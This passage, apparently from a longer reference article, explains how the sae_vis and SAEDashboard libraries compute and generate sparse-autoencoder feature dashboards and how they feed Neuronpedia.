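# sae_vis and SAEDashboard: libraries that build feature dashboards for sparse autoencoders

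## What a feature dashboard is and where the two libraries came from

sae_vis and SAEDashboard are open-source Python libraries for looking inside language models. Each takes a model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that someone has trained on that model, and a body of text, and writes out web pages known as feature dashboards. A feature is one of the many components into which an SAE splits a model's internal activity. Its dashboard gathers the evidence about it, such as the passages on which it fires most strongly and the next words it makes more or less likely, and researchers read the page to work out what the feature stands for. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, wrote sae_vis to reproduce pages that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2023. A group called Decode Research later copied the code and developed its copy, SAEDashboard, to make such pages in bulk.

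### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to study a model would be to look at one neuron at a time and note what activates it.

Trying to understand a language model by looking at its individual neurons mostly doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is doing from the fact that one of them is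 active.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given piece of text. It can therefore represent each one with its own overlapping combination of neurons, with only occasional interference. This is a hypothesis, supported by experiments on small models built to test it.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons don't overlap in this way, going as far as models in which only one neuron is active at a time, but the neurons still came out polysemantic. They explain why with a toy case. Take four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A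 and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. Because language models train on this kind of loss, the team stopped trying to build interpretable neurons and instead began decomposing the activations of a finished model.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let x be the activations at one place in the model for one token. The SAE computes

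f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from x, multiplies by the matrix W_enc, adds a second offset b_enc, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result f is a list with one entry per feature. The second line is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation of x, from f alone.

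A feature is one unit of this dictionary. Feature i has an encoder direction, a row of W_enc that determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, a column of W_dec that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The entry f_i is the feature activation, which measures how strongly feature i fires on this token. If only features 12 and 40 fire, with activations 3.1 and 0.8, then x̂ is b_dec plus 3.1 times the decoder direction of feature 12 plus 0.8 times that of feature 40.

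The training loss has two parts. One is the squared difference between x and x̂, so the SAE has to keep the information in x. The other, an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. This sparsity matters because recovering thousands of unknown numbers from a few hundred known ones is impossible in general, but becomes feasible when nearly all of the unknowns are zero.

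Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one run with 4,096 features, which they named A/1. Later SAEs have been trained on activations from other parts of larger models, and many use an activation function other than a plain ReLU, but a feature still has its two directions and its activation.

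### Why every feature needs a page of evidence

The training loss does not assign meanings to features. Run A/1 produces 4,096 rows and columns of numbers, and feature 3450 is the one at position 3450. There is also no good score for the dictionary as a whole. Bricken and colleagues tried a measure based on information theory, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They ended up using a mixture of signals, and the first on their list is manual inspection, so somebody has to look at the features.

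Readers can look at both when a feature fires and how its firing affects the model's output. An SAE trains only on the activations at one place in the model, not on what later computation does with them. So if a feature that fires on a certain kind of text also pushes the model to predict that kind of text, the agreement is real evidence, because training did not reward the SAE for it.

Feature 3450 is the paper's first worked example. It fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script accounts for only 25% of the tokens where the feature barely fires, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. A reader who saw only the strongest examples would think the feature more specific to Arabic script than it is, which is a reason to show weaker ones too. The tokens that the feature promotes most are largely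 Arabic characters and the fragments that make them up. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The team looked through the top 20 examples for every neuron in the model and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron.

The team acknowledges that they hand-picked this case. A computer can check whether a character belongs to the Arabic script, so they could score the feature over 40 million tokens. There is no such simple check for a feature that fires on text about fantasy games, so the evidence on its page matters more.

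### The pages that Anthropic published

Along with the paper, Anthropic put its evidence online for anyone to browse, covering every feature in 90 learned dictionaries. The page for a feature shows:

- passages from the dataset on which the feature fires, with the firing tokens highlighted, taken from several levels of activation;
- the feature's effect on the logits, which are the scores the model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities;
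- the effect of ablation, meaning what happens to the model's predictions when one removes the feature. Coloured underlines mark the tokens that the model then predicts better or worse.

Readers can search through the features. A second interface starts from one of 25 texts that Anthropic supplied and shows all the features active on each token. A map places similar features near each other.

All of this concerned Anthropic's own one-layer models. A researcher who had trained an SAE on another model had the equations and a good example to follow, but still needed software to produce the pages.

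### sae_vis, from first version to maintenance notice

McDougall wrote a first visualiser in late 2023, within months of Anthropic's paper. It showed one feature at a time, and users could adjust certain parameters but not the layout. Its early users included a researcher working on SAEs for attention layers, who later thanked McDougall for the "original library". The short description of version 0.2.8 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, already links to a guide for code contributors.

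In March 2024 McDougall rebuilt much of sae_vis. McDougall (2024) explains in *SAE Visualizer* that the new version could put several features on one page and gave users full control over its contents. It also drew its plots with D3, a JavaScript library for interactive graphics, so that hovering over a token can add a line to a histogram. Basic usage changed little.

The official announcement, *SAE-VIS* (McDougall, 2024), followed on 31 March 2024. It presents two kinds of page. The feature-centric view starts from one feature and is the direct counterpart of Anthropic's dashboards. The prompt-centric view starts from any prompt the user supplies and lists the features that score highest on it by one of several measures. In the replies, a commenter from Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the library had saved them from writing their own, and another from Neuronpedia, a website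 that hosts feature dashboards, reported using it extensively. *Announcing Neuronpedia* also credits McDougall with reproducing Anthropic's dashboards and lists sae_vis among the software the site runs on.

A run of small releases came next, many of them about fitting together with SAELens, a separate library for training and analysing SAEs. Then came version 0.3.0, which McDougall describes as a major refactor that removed complexity and added three things:

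- support for SAEs trained on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, together with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a model's activations;
- support for SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, with a display of which earlier token contributed most to a feature's firing;
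- labels that appear on hovering over a token and give its position in the dataset, along with the change in the probability of the correct next token when one ablates the feature.

After that, the log records fewer changes. Version 0.3.1 fixed a dependency, 0.3.3 removed automatic type-checking, and 0.3.6 removed the tests. These changes suggest that McDougall was winding down work on the library, which McDougall confirms in a note at the top of the project's description. McDougall still accepts contributions and is happy for others to build on the code, but "won't be actively maintaining it going forwards", in order to focus on a job. McDougall directs users to SAELens, where development continues. By then McDougall had also worked on SAEs with Anthropic, co-authoring *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) with Templeton, Conerly and colleagues. That paper extended the method from a one-layer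 model to Claude 3 Sonnet.

The latest release on the package index in December 2026 is 0.3.7, which probably dates from around March 2026. The index shows no upload date, but the *sae_vis* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks code repositories, dated the last code change to about a month before April 2026. The 0.3.7 upload also used a much newer version of the packaging tool Poetry than 0.3.6 did (2.3.2 against 1.8.3), which fits a long gap between the releases. McDougall's version history has no entry for 0.3.7, so the release seems to be upkeep rather than a sign that development has resumed.

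### Why Decode Research made its own copy

McDougall released sae_vis under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. Decode Research did so in 2024 to make SAEDashboard. The group is listed as its author, and the code is in Joseph Bloom's GitHub account, which also hosted SAELens. Bloom already had a connection to sae_vis, since McDougall's announcement in March had invited would-be contributors to write to either of them.

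SAEDashboard is a detached fork, a copy with no remaining link to the original, so changes to one don't reach the other unless someone copies them over. The release logs and project descriptions suggest that the split happened around the middle of 2024. The description of SAELens 3.0.0, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, still directed users to sae_vis for dashboards. By about version 3.12.2, its developers had rewritten the tutorials to use SAEDashboard, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI. The fork's first descriptions include McDougall's version history only up to 0.2.17, which means that Decode Research made its copy before the 0.3.0 refactor and did not inherit the Othello and attention features listed above.

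The best evidence for why the developers forked sae_vis is a to-do list on an early release page, PyPI's *SAEDashboard*. They call the fork a work in progress and say they want to get a server with graphics processors (GPUs) to test generating dashboards on several GPUs at once. They also plan to profile the code on multiple GPUs to measure where the time goes, and to split the work across parallel jobs to get everything "moving much faster". McDougall's old description appears below the list, with the command for installing sae_vis instead of SAEDashboard.

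Every item on the to-do list is about speed, and none is about what a dashboard looks like. The list doesn't state the developers' reasons, but it fits the difference in use. A researcher inspecting ten features can wait for ten pages, but a website with a page for every feature, in dictionaries that may hold tens of thousands of them, needs the work to run on many machines at once. The same list was still there at version 0.6.3 on PyPI, so either the plans took a while or the list was out of date. By version 0.7.3 on PyPI, the developers had written a new description, in which they credit McDougall's library as the basis and list "feature dashboard creation at scale" among their additions.

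## How the feature and prompt views are computed

sae_vis and SAEDashboard build a page in the same basic way. The software runs a model over a dataset, records the activations at one place in the model, passes them through the SAE's encoder and collects statistics for each feature. It then writes the results to an HTML file that opens in a browser. The developers' package descriptions mention most of the panels but give hardly any formulas. For those, the best guide is the work of Bricken and colleagues, whose pages McDougall set out to reproduce. Most of the rest follows from the definition of an SAE.

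### From tokens to a page

SAEDashboard's PyPI page has a short example that loads GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, and an SAE trained on the model's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The user supplies a tokenised dataset, a list of features (the example takes the first 256) and a hook point, which names the place to read activations from. In the example, the hook point is the residual stream just before layer 6, which is halfway through the model because layers are numbered from 0.

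For each token, the software computes the feature activations f from the activations x at the hook point. It uses the decoder only later, to work out how a feature affects the model's output. A final command saves the feature-centric view as an HTML file. In sae_vis, a dropdown at the top left of this view switches between features.

Before generating anything, the example rescales the SAE so that every decoder direction has length 1. The original scale is arbitrary, because a feature that fires at 3 with a decoder direction of length 2 adds the same thing to the reconstruction as it would if it fired at 6 with a direction of length 1. Without a common scale, comparing activations or logit effects between features would make little sense.

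The size of the dataset limits how many examples a page can show. For an SAE at this hook point, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would have only about three examples, and all of them would count as "top" examples. In Bricken and colleagues' run A/1, 292 of the 4,096 features fired less than once in a million tokens.

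### Top activating examples and weaker ones

For this panel, the software ranks places in the dataset by the feature's activation and shows the highest, each with surrounding text. For the weaker examples, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. They had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples but show other meanings at lower activations. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) similarly showed raters the top 20 examples for each feature, plus random ones from lower ranges, using an open-source visualiser they had modified.

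The intervals cover equal ranges of activation, so they can hold very different numbers of tokens. If a feature's maximum activation is 11, for example, the interval from 10 to 11 might contain five tokens and the one from 0 to 1 might contain fifty thousand, but the page shows a handful from each. Counting the examples on the page is therefore a poor way to judge what the feature usually fires on.

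### The activation histogram and the firing rate

The histogram shows how many tokens fall at each level of activation. It leaves out zeros because their count would be far larger than the other counts. The firing rate is the fraction of tokens in the dataset with a non-zero activation. For example, a feature that fires on 3,100 tokens out of 3.1 million has a rate of 0.1%.

A rate of zero may mean the feature is dead, or only that the sample was too small. Bricken and colleagues found 168 features in A/1 that never fired in 100 million examples. Kissane and colleagues used a looser cut-off and set aside any feature that did not fire at least once in 100,000 inputs.

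Bricken and colleagues also plot the histogram with each token weighted by its activation. If a feature fires at 0.5 on 90 tokens and at 9 on another 10, the weak firings make up 90% of the unweighted histogram but only a third of the total activation. When the weak examples look like noise and the strong ones share a clear theme, the weighted plot better shows how much the noise matters.

### The logit table

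This panel estimates which next tokens a feature makes more or less likely. The model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce one logit per token. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction d by the same matrix gives its logit effect, W_U d. The page lists the tokens with the largest positive and negative values and plots the values for the whole vocabulary in a histogram.

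If the SAE reads from somewhere other than the residual stream, d must first be multiplied by the weights that map from there to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues decompose neuron activations, so they multiply d by the neurons' output weights before applying the unembedding. For attention layers, Kissane and colleagues use W_U W_O d, where W_O is the attention layer's output matrix.

In a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream and three tokens, let d = (1, −0.5) and suppose the feature has an activation of 3 on some token. Removing the feature subtracts three times its logit effects from the logits.

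| Next token | Row of W_U | Logit effect | Logit, with feature | Logit, without | Probability, with | Probability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| C | (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Removing the feature makes token A very unlikely. Token C's probability more than triples even though its logit doesn't change, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit wouldn't change the probabilities, so the zero point of a logit table is a convention. Bricken and colleagues shift the values so that the median token's value is zero, as it already is in the toy model.

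The same arithmetic is one reason to care less about weak firings. Each unit of activation multiplies the odds of A against C by e² (about 7), so a firing at 3 multiplies them by e⁶ (about 400).

The toy model leaves out the normalisation that a real model applies just before the unembedding. This step rescales the whole residual stream, so a feature's effect depends on everything else in the stream. Bricken and colleagues replace the normalisation with a fixed approximation, so each feature can have one table for all contexts.

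A feature's positive logits are usually easier to interpret than its negative ones. For example, one Neuronpedia feature in GPT-2 small has the automated explanation "words related to dashboards", but the tokens it suppresses most include "psons" (−0.75), "zzo" (−0.74) and "ervation" (−0.70). *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a post from the MATS research training programme, describes uninterpretable negative logits as common. It also describes the typical histogram as roughly a bell curve, with a few outliers on the right that often form a recognisable group of tokens.

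Other histogram shapes can reveal patterns that are hard to see in the table. Some features have two humps, one for tokens that begin with a space and one for tokens that don't, which wouldn't be obvious from a list of ten tokens. The table for feature 89, another example in the post, suggests that it promotes two-letter capitalised tokens beginning with a space. When the researchers split the histogram by whether a token was in capitals, they found that the feature promotes all-capitals tokens much more broadly.

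### Why the table captures only the direct path

A feature can affect the output directly, through its decoder direction d travelling along the residual stream to the unembedding, and indirectly, through later layers that read d and change their own outputs. W_U d measures only the direct effect.

In the toy model, suppose a later layer reacts to the feature by adding (−2.5, 0) to the residual stream. That changes the three logits by −5, 0 and −2.5. The direct effects were 6, −1.5 and 0, so the total effects are 1, −1.5 and −2.5. The boost to token A has fallen from 6 to 1, but the dashboard would still list A at the top with a logit effect of 2.

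Bricken and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because their model has one layer, with only the final normalisation between the neurons and the output. They still warn that a table can overstate a feature's effect, because the activations may be too small for the weights to matter, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. They used ablation to check for this.

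In a deeper model, the logit table is weaker evidence for SAEs at earlier layers, because more layers follow that can cancel, amplify or redirect a feature's effect. A feature just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small has six layers after it, and a feature in layer 0 has almost the whole model after it. Some early features may mainly provide input to later layers. For those features, a meaningless logit table would be expected and would be little evidence about whether the feature is real.

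Reading an intermediate direction through the final unembedding is a standard technique called the logit lens, and researchers have tried to improve on it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes fitted lenses, such as the tuned lens, which learn from a body of text how to transform an intermediate state before decoding it. The drawback is that the choice of text can influence which tokens the lens predicts. *Query Lens* (ICML 2026) adds the effects that pass through later parts of the model, and yields coherent sets of tokens for some features that the logit lens leaves uninterpretable.

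### The ablation figure

Ablation measures how a feature affects the model's predictions on a particular passage. Bricken and colleagues run the model on the text up to the neurons, set the feature to zero on every token, run the rest of the model, and compare the predictions. On their pages, a blue underline marks a token that the feature helped the model predict, and a red underline marks one that it made harder to predict. A feature that fires on one token affects the prediction of the next, so the underline usually appears one token after the highlight.

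The hover labels in sae_vis show this effect as the change in the correct next token's probability. In the toy example, if A is the correct token, its probability falls from 0.84 to 0.007. If C is correct, its probability rises from 0.11 to 0.37, so the feature was making the prediction worse on that passage.

McDougall doesn't say in the version history whether the software reruns the later layers after removing the feature. If it does, the figure includes indirect effects and is an independent check on the logit table. If it only subtracts the feature's direct contribution at the end, as in the toy calculation, the figure leaves out indirect effects, as the table does, and agreement between the two panels would be much less reassuring.

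### Correlated neurons and features

This panel lists the neurons whose activations have the highest correlation with the feature's across tokens. It helps a reader see whether the feature is new or merely duplicates a neuron. Bricken and colleagues also tried picking the neurons with the largest weights in the decoder direction, but found correlation more reliable, possibly because neurons differ in scale.

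Some neuron will always rank first, so the size of the correlation matters more than the ranking. The neuron that best matches the Arabic script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It is also the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. The best match for a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing data as text, has a correlation of 0.18.

The panel can also compare features with other features. Early versions of sae_vis could compare them with the features of a second SAE, which McDougall calls encoder B. This can show whether separate training runs find the same features. Bricken and colleagues compared features across two models that differed only in their random starting points, and found a counterpart to the Arabic feature with a correlation of 0.91. Version 0.2.9 of sae_vis added a table of correlations between features of the same SAE.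 Neuronpedia also ranks features by cosine similarity, which compares their directions instead of their activations, so two features can rank as similar even if they rarely activate together.

### The prompt-centric view

The prompt-centric view shows which features matter in a given piece of text. The user picks a token and a metric from a dropdown, as McDougall explains in *SAE-VIS*, and the page ranks the features by that metric for that token.

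McDougall refers to "a variety of different metrics" in the announcement without naming them. Three obvious candidates are the size of the activation, its quantile (how high it is compared with the feature's other activations) and the effect of ablation on the loss. They can give completely different answers. Take the toy model again, with the same logits of 4, 1 and 2 and with A as the correct next token, and suppose that three features are active:

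| Feature | Activation | Quantile | Logit effects on A, B, C | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 30% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 99% | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.24 |
| R | 3 | 50% | 2, −0.5, 0 | 4.81 |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. P has the largest activation, although it is weak for P. P raises every logit equally, so removing it doesn't change the loss, at least by the direct path. Q is firing about as strongly as it ever does, so it may be the best clue to what is unusual about this text. R's activation is unremarkable, both in size and relative to its own usual range, but the model's correct prediction depends on R.

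Computing a quantile requires the feature's distribution over a dataset, not just the prompt. The result also depends on whether that distribution includes zeros. If it does, and the feature fires on 1% of tokens, even its weakest activation is at about the 99th percentile. The effect on loss can't be computed for the last token of a prompt, because the next token is unknown.

### Attention layers and OthelloGPT

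An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For SAEs trained on these layers, a reader also wants to know where that information came from. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' combined outputs and used direct feature attribution (DFA) to trace each feature firing back to its sources.

The method works because a head's output is a sum of the value vectors v_s of earlier tokens s, each multiplied by an attention weight a_s. If w is the part of the feature's encoder direction that applies to this head's output, token s contributes a_s (w · v_s) to the feature's activation before the ReLU. Summing these contributions over all tokens and heads gives that activation, apart from the offsets.

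One of the team's examples is a feature that predicts "board" because "board" followed the same word earlier. It fires on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "board" a weight of 0.7 and the first "black" a weight of 0.2, and that w · v is 5 and 1 respectively. The contributions are 3.5 and 0.2, so nearly all of the activation comes from "board", the token that sae_vis would display. DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that the information came from "board" but not why the head attended to it.

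Kissane and colleagues' dashboards also estimate how much each head contributes to a feature. They split the decoder direction into one slice per head and compare the slices' lengths. With two heads and slices of length 3 and 1, the first head has a 75% share. Unlike DFA, this estimate uses only the weights, so it is the same for every text.

For SAEs trained on OthelloGPT, the logit effects apply to moves instead of words. A linear probe on this model is a direction in its activations that corresponds to a fact about the board, such as whether a certain square is occupied. McDougall's version history mentions probes in "input / output space" but gives no formula. The page probably compares a probe with the feature's encoder direction for input and with its decoder direction for output. Under that reading, if the probe for an occupied square is (1, 0), a feature with encoder direction (0.8,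 0.6) and decoder direction (0, 1) would score 0.8 for input and 0 for output. The feature would respond to the square being occupied without writing that fact back into the model's activations.

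## How SAEDashboard generates the pages on Neuronpedia

SAEDashboard has two entry points, both Python classes that take a list of settings and run the whole job. SaeVisRunner produces an HTML file that a researcher can open on their own computer. NeuronpediaRunner handles larger jobs, usually a whole SAE, and writes data for Neuronpedia to import.

### SaeVisRunner and its settings

The GPT-2 small example on PyPI uses a ready-made SAE from the SAELens collection. Two names identify it, one for the set it belongs to (gpt2-small-res-jb) and one for its place in the model (blocks.6.hook_resid_pre). SAEDashboard works with any SAE in that collection. The other choices go into a configuration object:

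| Setting | Value in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| hook_point | copied from the SAE's own configuration | where in the model to read activations |
| features | 0 to 255 | which features get a dashboard |
| minibatch_size_features | 64 | how many features to process at once (here, four batches) |
| minibatch_size_tokens | 256 | how much text goes through the model in one pass |
| device | cuda | whether to run on an Nvidia GPU or on the processor |
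| dtype | bfloat16 | the number format for the calculations |

Copying the hook point from the SAE avoids a mistake that would be hard to spot. Every layer of GPT-2 small passes on a list of 768 numbers, so an SAE trained on the input to layer 6 would run on activations from layer 9 without an error, and the software would produce misleading dashboards.

The bfloat16 format uses 2 bytes per number instead of the usual 4, which saves memory but loses precision. Between 4 and 8 it can represent only multiples of 1/32, so activations of 5.00 and 5.01 are both stored as 5. That could change the order of two nearly equal top examples, but it's unlikely to change what a reader concludes from them.

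### Why the software processes features in batches

The number of features processed at once hardly matters for a job with 256 features, but a job covering a whole SAE can run out of memory if the batches are too large. For example, 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each contain 1.28 million tokens. For an SAE with 65,536 features, storing every feature activation on those tokens at 4 bytes each would take about 336 GB, more than most GPUs can hold. Storing the activations of 64 features takes about 328 MB. The software can collect the statistics for those 64, discard the activations and move on to the next 64, finishing after 1,024 batches.

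A program could instead go through the text in pieces and handle all the features at once, but some panels make that awkward. For instance, sampling weaker examples from equal intervals requires the feature's maximum activation, which isn't available until the program has processed all the text. Working in batches of features avoids this problem because all of each feature's activations are in memory together. The program could also store only the non-zero activations. For an SAE with 40 active features per token, this would take only about 400 MB for 1.28 million tokens, at 8 bytes for each value and its position, but the code would be more complicated.

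Each batch of features needs the model's own activations for every token, so a program that reran the model for each batch would process the same 1.28 million tokens 1,024 times, or 1.3 billion tokens in all. With a large model, these runs would account for almost all the computation. Running Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, as far as layer 50 takes roughly 90 billion arithmetic operations per token, while encoding 64 features takes about one million. Doubling the batch to 128 features would halve the number of model runs but double the memory needed for feature activations.

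The software can avoid most of the repetition by running the model once, saving its activations to disk and reading them back for each batch. Llama 3.3 70B represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so at 2 bytes per number the saved file would be about 21 GB. SAEDashboard appears to do something like this, since Neuronpedia's setup guide includes a step to clear out old data by deleting a folder named cached_activations before generating new dashboards. Otherwise, leftover activations from another layer or dataset could presumably end up in the new pages.

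The batches don't depend on each other, so eight machines could process 128 each and finish in about an eighth of the time. This doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and unless the machines share a cache, each one has to run the model separately.

### From NeuronpediaRunner to a public page

To run NeuronpediaRunner, users must specify which SAE to load, what to call it on Neuronpedia, which dataset to use, how many prompts to take from it and how many features to process at a time. The dataset comes from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Users can also set a sparsity threshold for features and turn on logging with the service Weights & Biases.

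The short example on PyPI uses 1,000 prompts. Neuronpedia's guide has a fuller one for an SAE with about 32,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. It uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens and processes 128 features at a time. The run therefore takes about 250 batches, each with 1.6 GB of feature activations at 4 bytes per number. The model runs in bfloat16, but the SAE uses the more precise 4-byte format. Neuronpedia estimates that the job takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size, and recommends using text from the model's training dataset.

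The runner's output is a folder of dashboard data, with several steps before and after it in the guide:

1. Upload the SAE to Hugging Face in a format that SAELens can load.
2. Download the code of SAELens and add the SAE to its list of pretrained SAEs, including the address that its pages should have on Neuronpedia.
3. Download SAEDashboard, set it to use the edited copy of SAELens, and run NeuronpediaRunner from the command line.
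4. Convert the results with a script from Neuronpedia's code repository.
5. Get the converted files into Neuronpedia's online storage.
6. Import them from there into a Neuronpedia database.

Anyone can do the first four steps, but outsiders have to email the Neuronpedia team for the fifth. The documented route requires this even for people who want the pages only on their own local copy of Neuronpedia, because that copy imports its data from the team's storage. The developers mark this part of the guide as under construction.

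On PyPI, SAEDashboard's developers say the Neuronpedia integration requires an account and is "currently only used internally", and they offer the runner for "internal use or advanced analysis". But the code is public, and Neuronpedia wrote its guide for people who want to make their own dashboards, so the internal part is mainly the publishing.

Researchers who don't want to run any of this can ask Neuronpedia to host their SAE. They fill in a form that takes less than five minutes, and the team promises to reply within 72 hours. Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, an undated help page, says the process is "somewhat manual" and will soon be automatic. In March 2024, a commenter from Neuronpedia said under McDougall's *sae vis announcement post* that direct import of the library's exports was coming soon, but the guide still had the email step in April 2026.

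### What Neuronpedia adds to a dashboard

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It became a role-playing game in which people wrote explanations of neurons (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, turned the site into a platform for interpretability researchers.

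A local HTML file contains only what the software computed when it made the file. Neuronpedia keeps its dashboards in a database and connects them to servers that can run the models, which allows several things that a file can't offer:

- **Automated interpretation.** A language model writes a short explanation of a feature from its dashboard data. Neuronpedia's server for this uses Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, which can also score explanations.
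- **Live testing.** Users can type their own text and see whether a feature fires on it. If a feature's top examples are all about Star Wars, for example, a user can try other science fiction to see whether the feature is broader than that.
- **Steering.** Users can push the model's activations along a feature's direction while the model writes, and see how the text changes. This tests a feature's effect on the whole model, where the logit table shows only its direct effect.
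- **Search.** Users can search explanations by meaning, so that "cat" also finds "feline" and "tabby". They can also enter a passage and find the features that fire most strongly on it.

Each model needs its own server for live testing and steering. Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, so anyone can run a copy, but a new copy starts with an empty database and no model server. The setup instructions support only one model server at a time on a local machine because each server uses a lot of memory.

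### Reading a page for Llama 3.3 70B

Feature 65430 of an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B shows how these settings appear on a public page. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released the SAE, which reads the residual stream just after layer 50. Neuronpedia lists the dataset as LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and the amount of text as 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The feature's firing rate, which Neuronpedia calls activation density, is 0.142%. If that figure comes from the same 1.28 million tokens, the feature fired on about 1,800 of them.

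The positive logits are clearly related. The strongest is " examples" (0.34), followed by " example" (0.29), with versions of "sample" and " tutorial" further down. Two entries look like gibberish because the page displays the bytes of non-Latin text as the wrong characters. They are the Russian word "пример" and the Chinese character "例", which both mean "example", so the feature promotes the same idea in at least three languages. The negative logits, such as "ansi" (−0.10), " Toolbox" (−0.09) and " Raphael" (−0.09), are small and seem unrelated.

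Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the explanation, "tutorials and examples". The method's label, np_acts-logits-general, suggests that Gemini received the feature's logits as well as its activations. If so, the match between the explanation and the logit table is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because Gemini could have written it from the table alone.

The best check would be the passages on which the feature fires, but a saved copy of the page shows "No Known Activations" in their place. The feature must fire sometimes, given its density, so either the examples failed to load or they were missing from the database.

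Neuronpedia doesn't list the SAE's size on the page. Feature numbers start at 0, so the SAE must have at least 65,431 features. The total is probably 65,536, a power of two and exactly eight times the width of the model's residual stream. If so, the memory calculation above applies to this page, and all the features at once would need 336 GB.

It's also likely that SAEDashboard generated the data, because the prompt count and prompt length correspond to settings of NeuronpediaRunner and the panels match its output. However, Neuronpedia can host data from other software, and the page doesn't list the program that produced it.

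The amount of text varies between SAEs. For a feature of Gemma 2 2B with the explanation "references to grants and funding", Neuronpedia used 36,864 prompts of the same length, or 4.7 million tokens. That is almost four times as much as for the Llama feature, so it helps to check the prompt count before treating a short list of examples as a sign of a bad feature. A bot requested the Gemma explanation from GPT-4o mini, and nobody had scored it.

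### Forty million dashboards for Gemma Scope

That Gemma feature belongs to Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges of Decode Research asked for a grant on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, to generate 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, with an automated explanation for each. They had already made about 20% of the dashboards and planned to spend the whole grant on computing.

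At 32,000 features per run, 40 million features would take about 1,250 runs. If each run took between 30 minutes and three hours, as Neuronpedia's guide estimates, a single machine would need roughly 600 to 3,750 hours, not counting the explanations. The larger Gemma models would take longer.

The size of the grant is unclear. The applicants wrote that they had agreed the amount in advance, but their description doesn't include it. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it, but the project isn't on Manifund's list of his donations. The list does include $6,800 to Decode Research for a separate project to support SAELens and other work. Another commenter, Austin Chen, supported the grant but found the proposal "a bit sparse" and asked the team to publish the dashboards and link to them. Lin then added more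 detail and explained that the team had been cautious about what Google DeepMind would want to reveal.

Lin reported that by March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and other concepts from 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion activation records. The public data came to over 4 TB, or roughly 70 KB per feature. The 60 million could include the 40 million planned dashboards, but Lin doesn't say how many were for Gemma Scope.

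### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

SAEDashboard can also make dashboards for transcoders and skip transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, while an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe what the layer computes. Researchers usually train transcoders on a model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear connection from input to output.

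In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer but helps to predict the output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up contributions from all the features at or before it:

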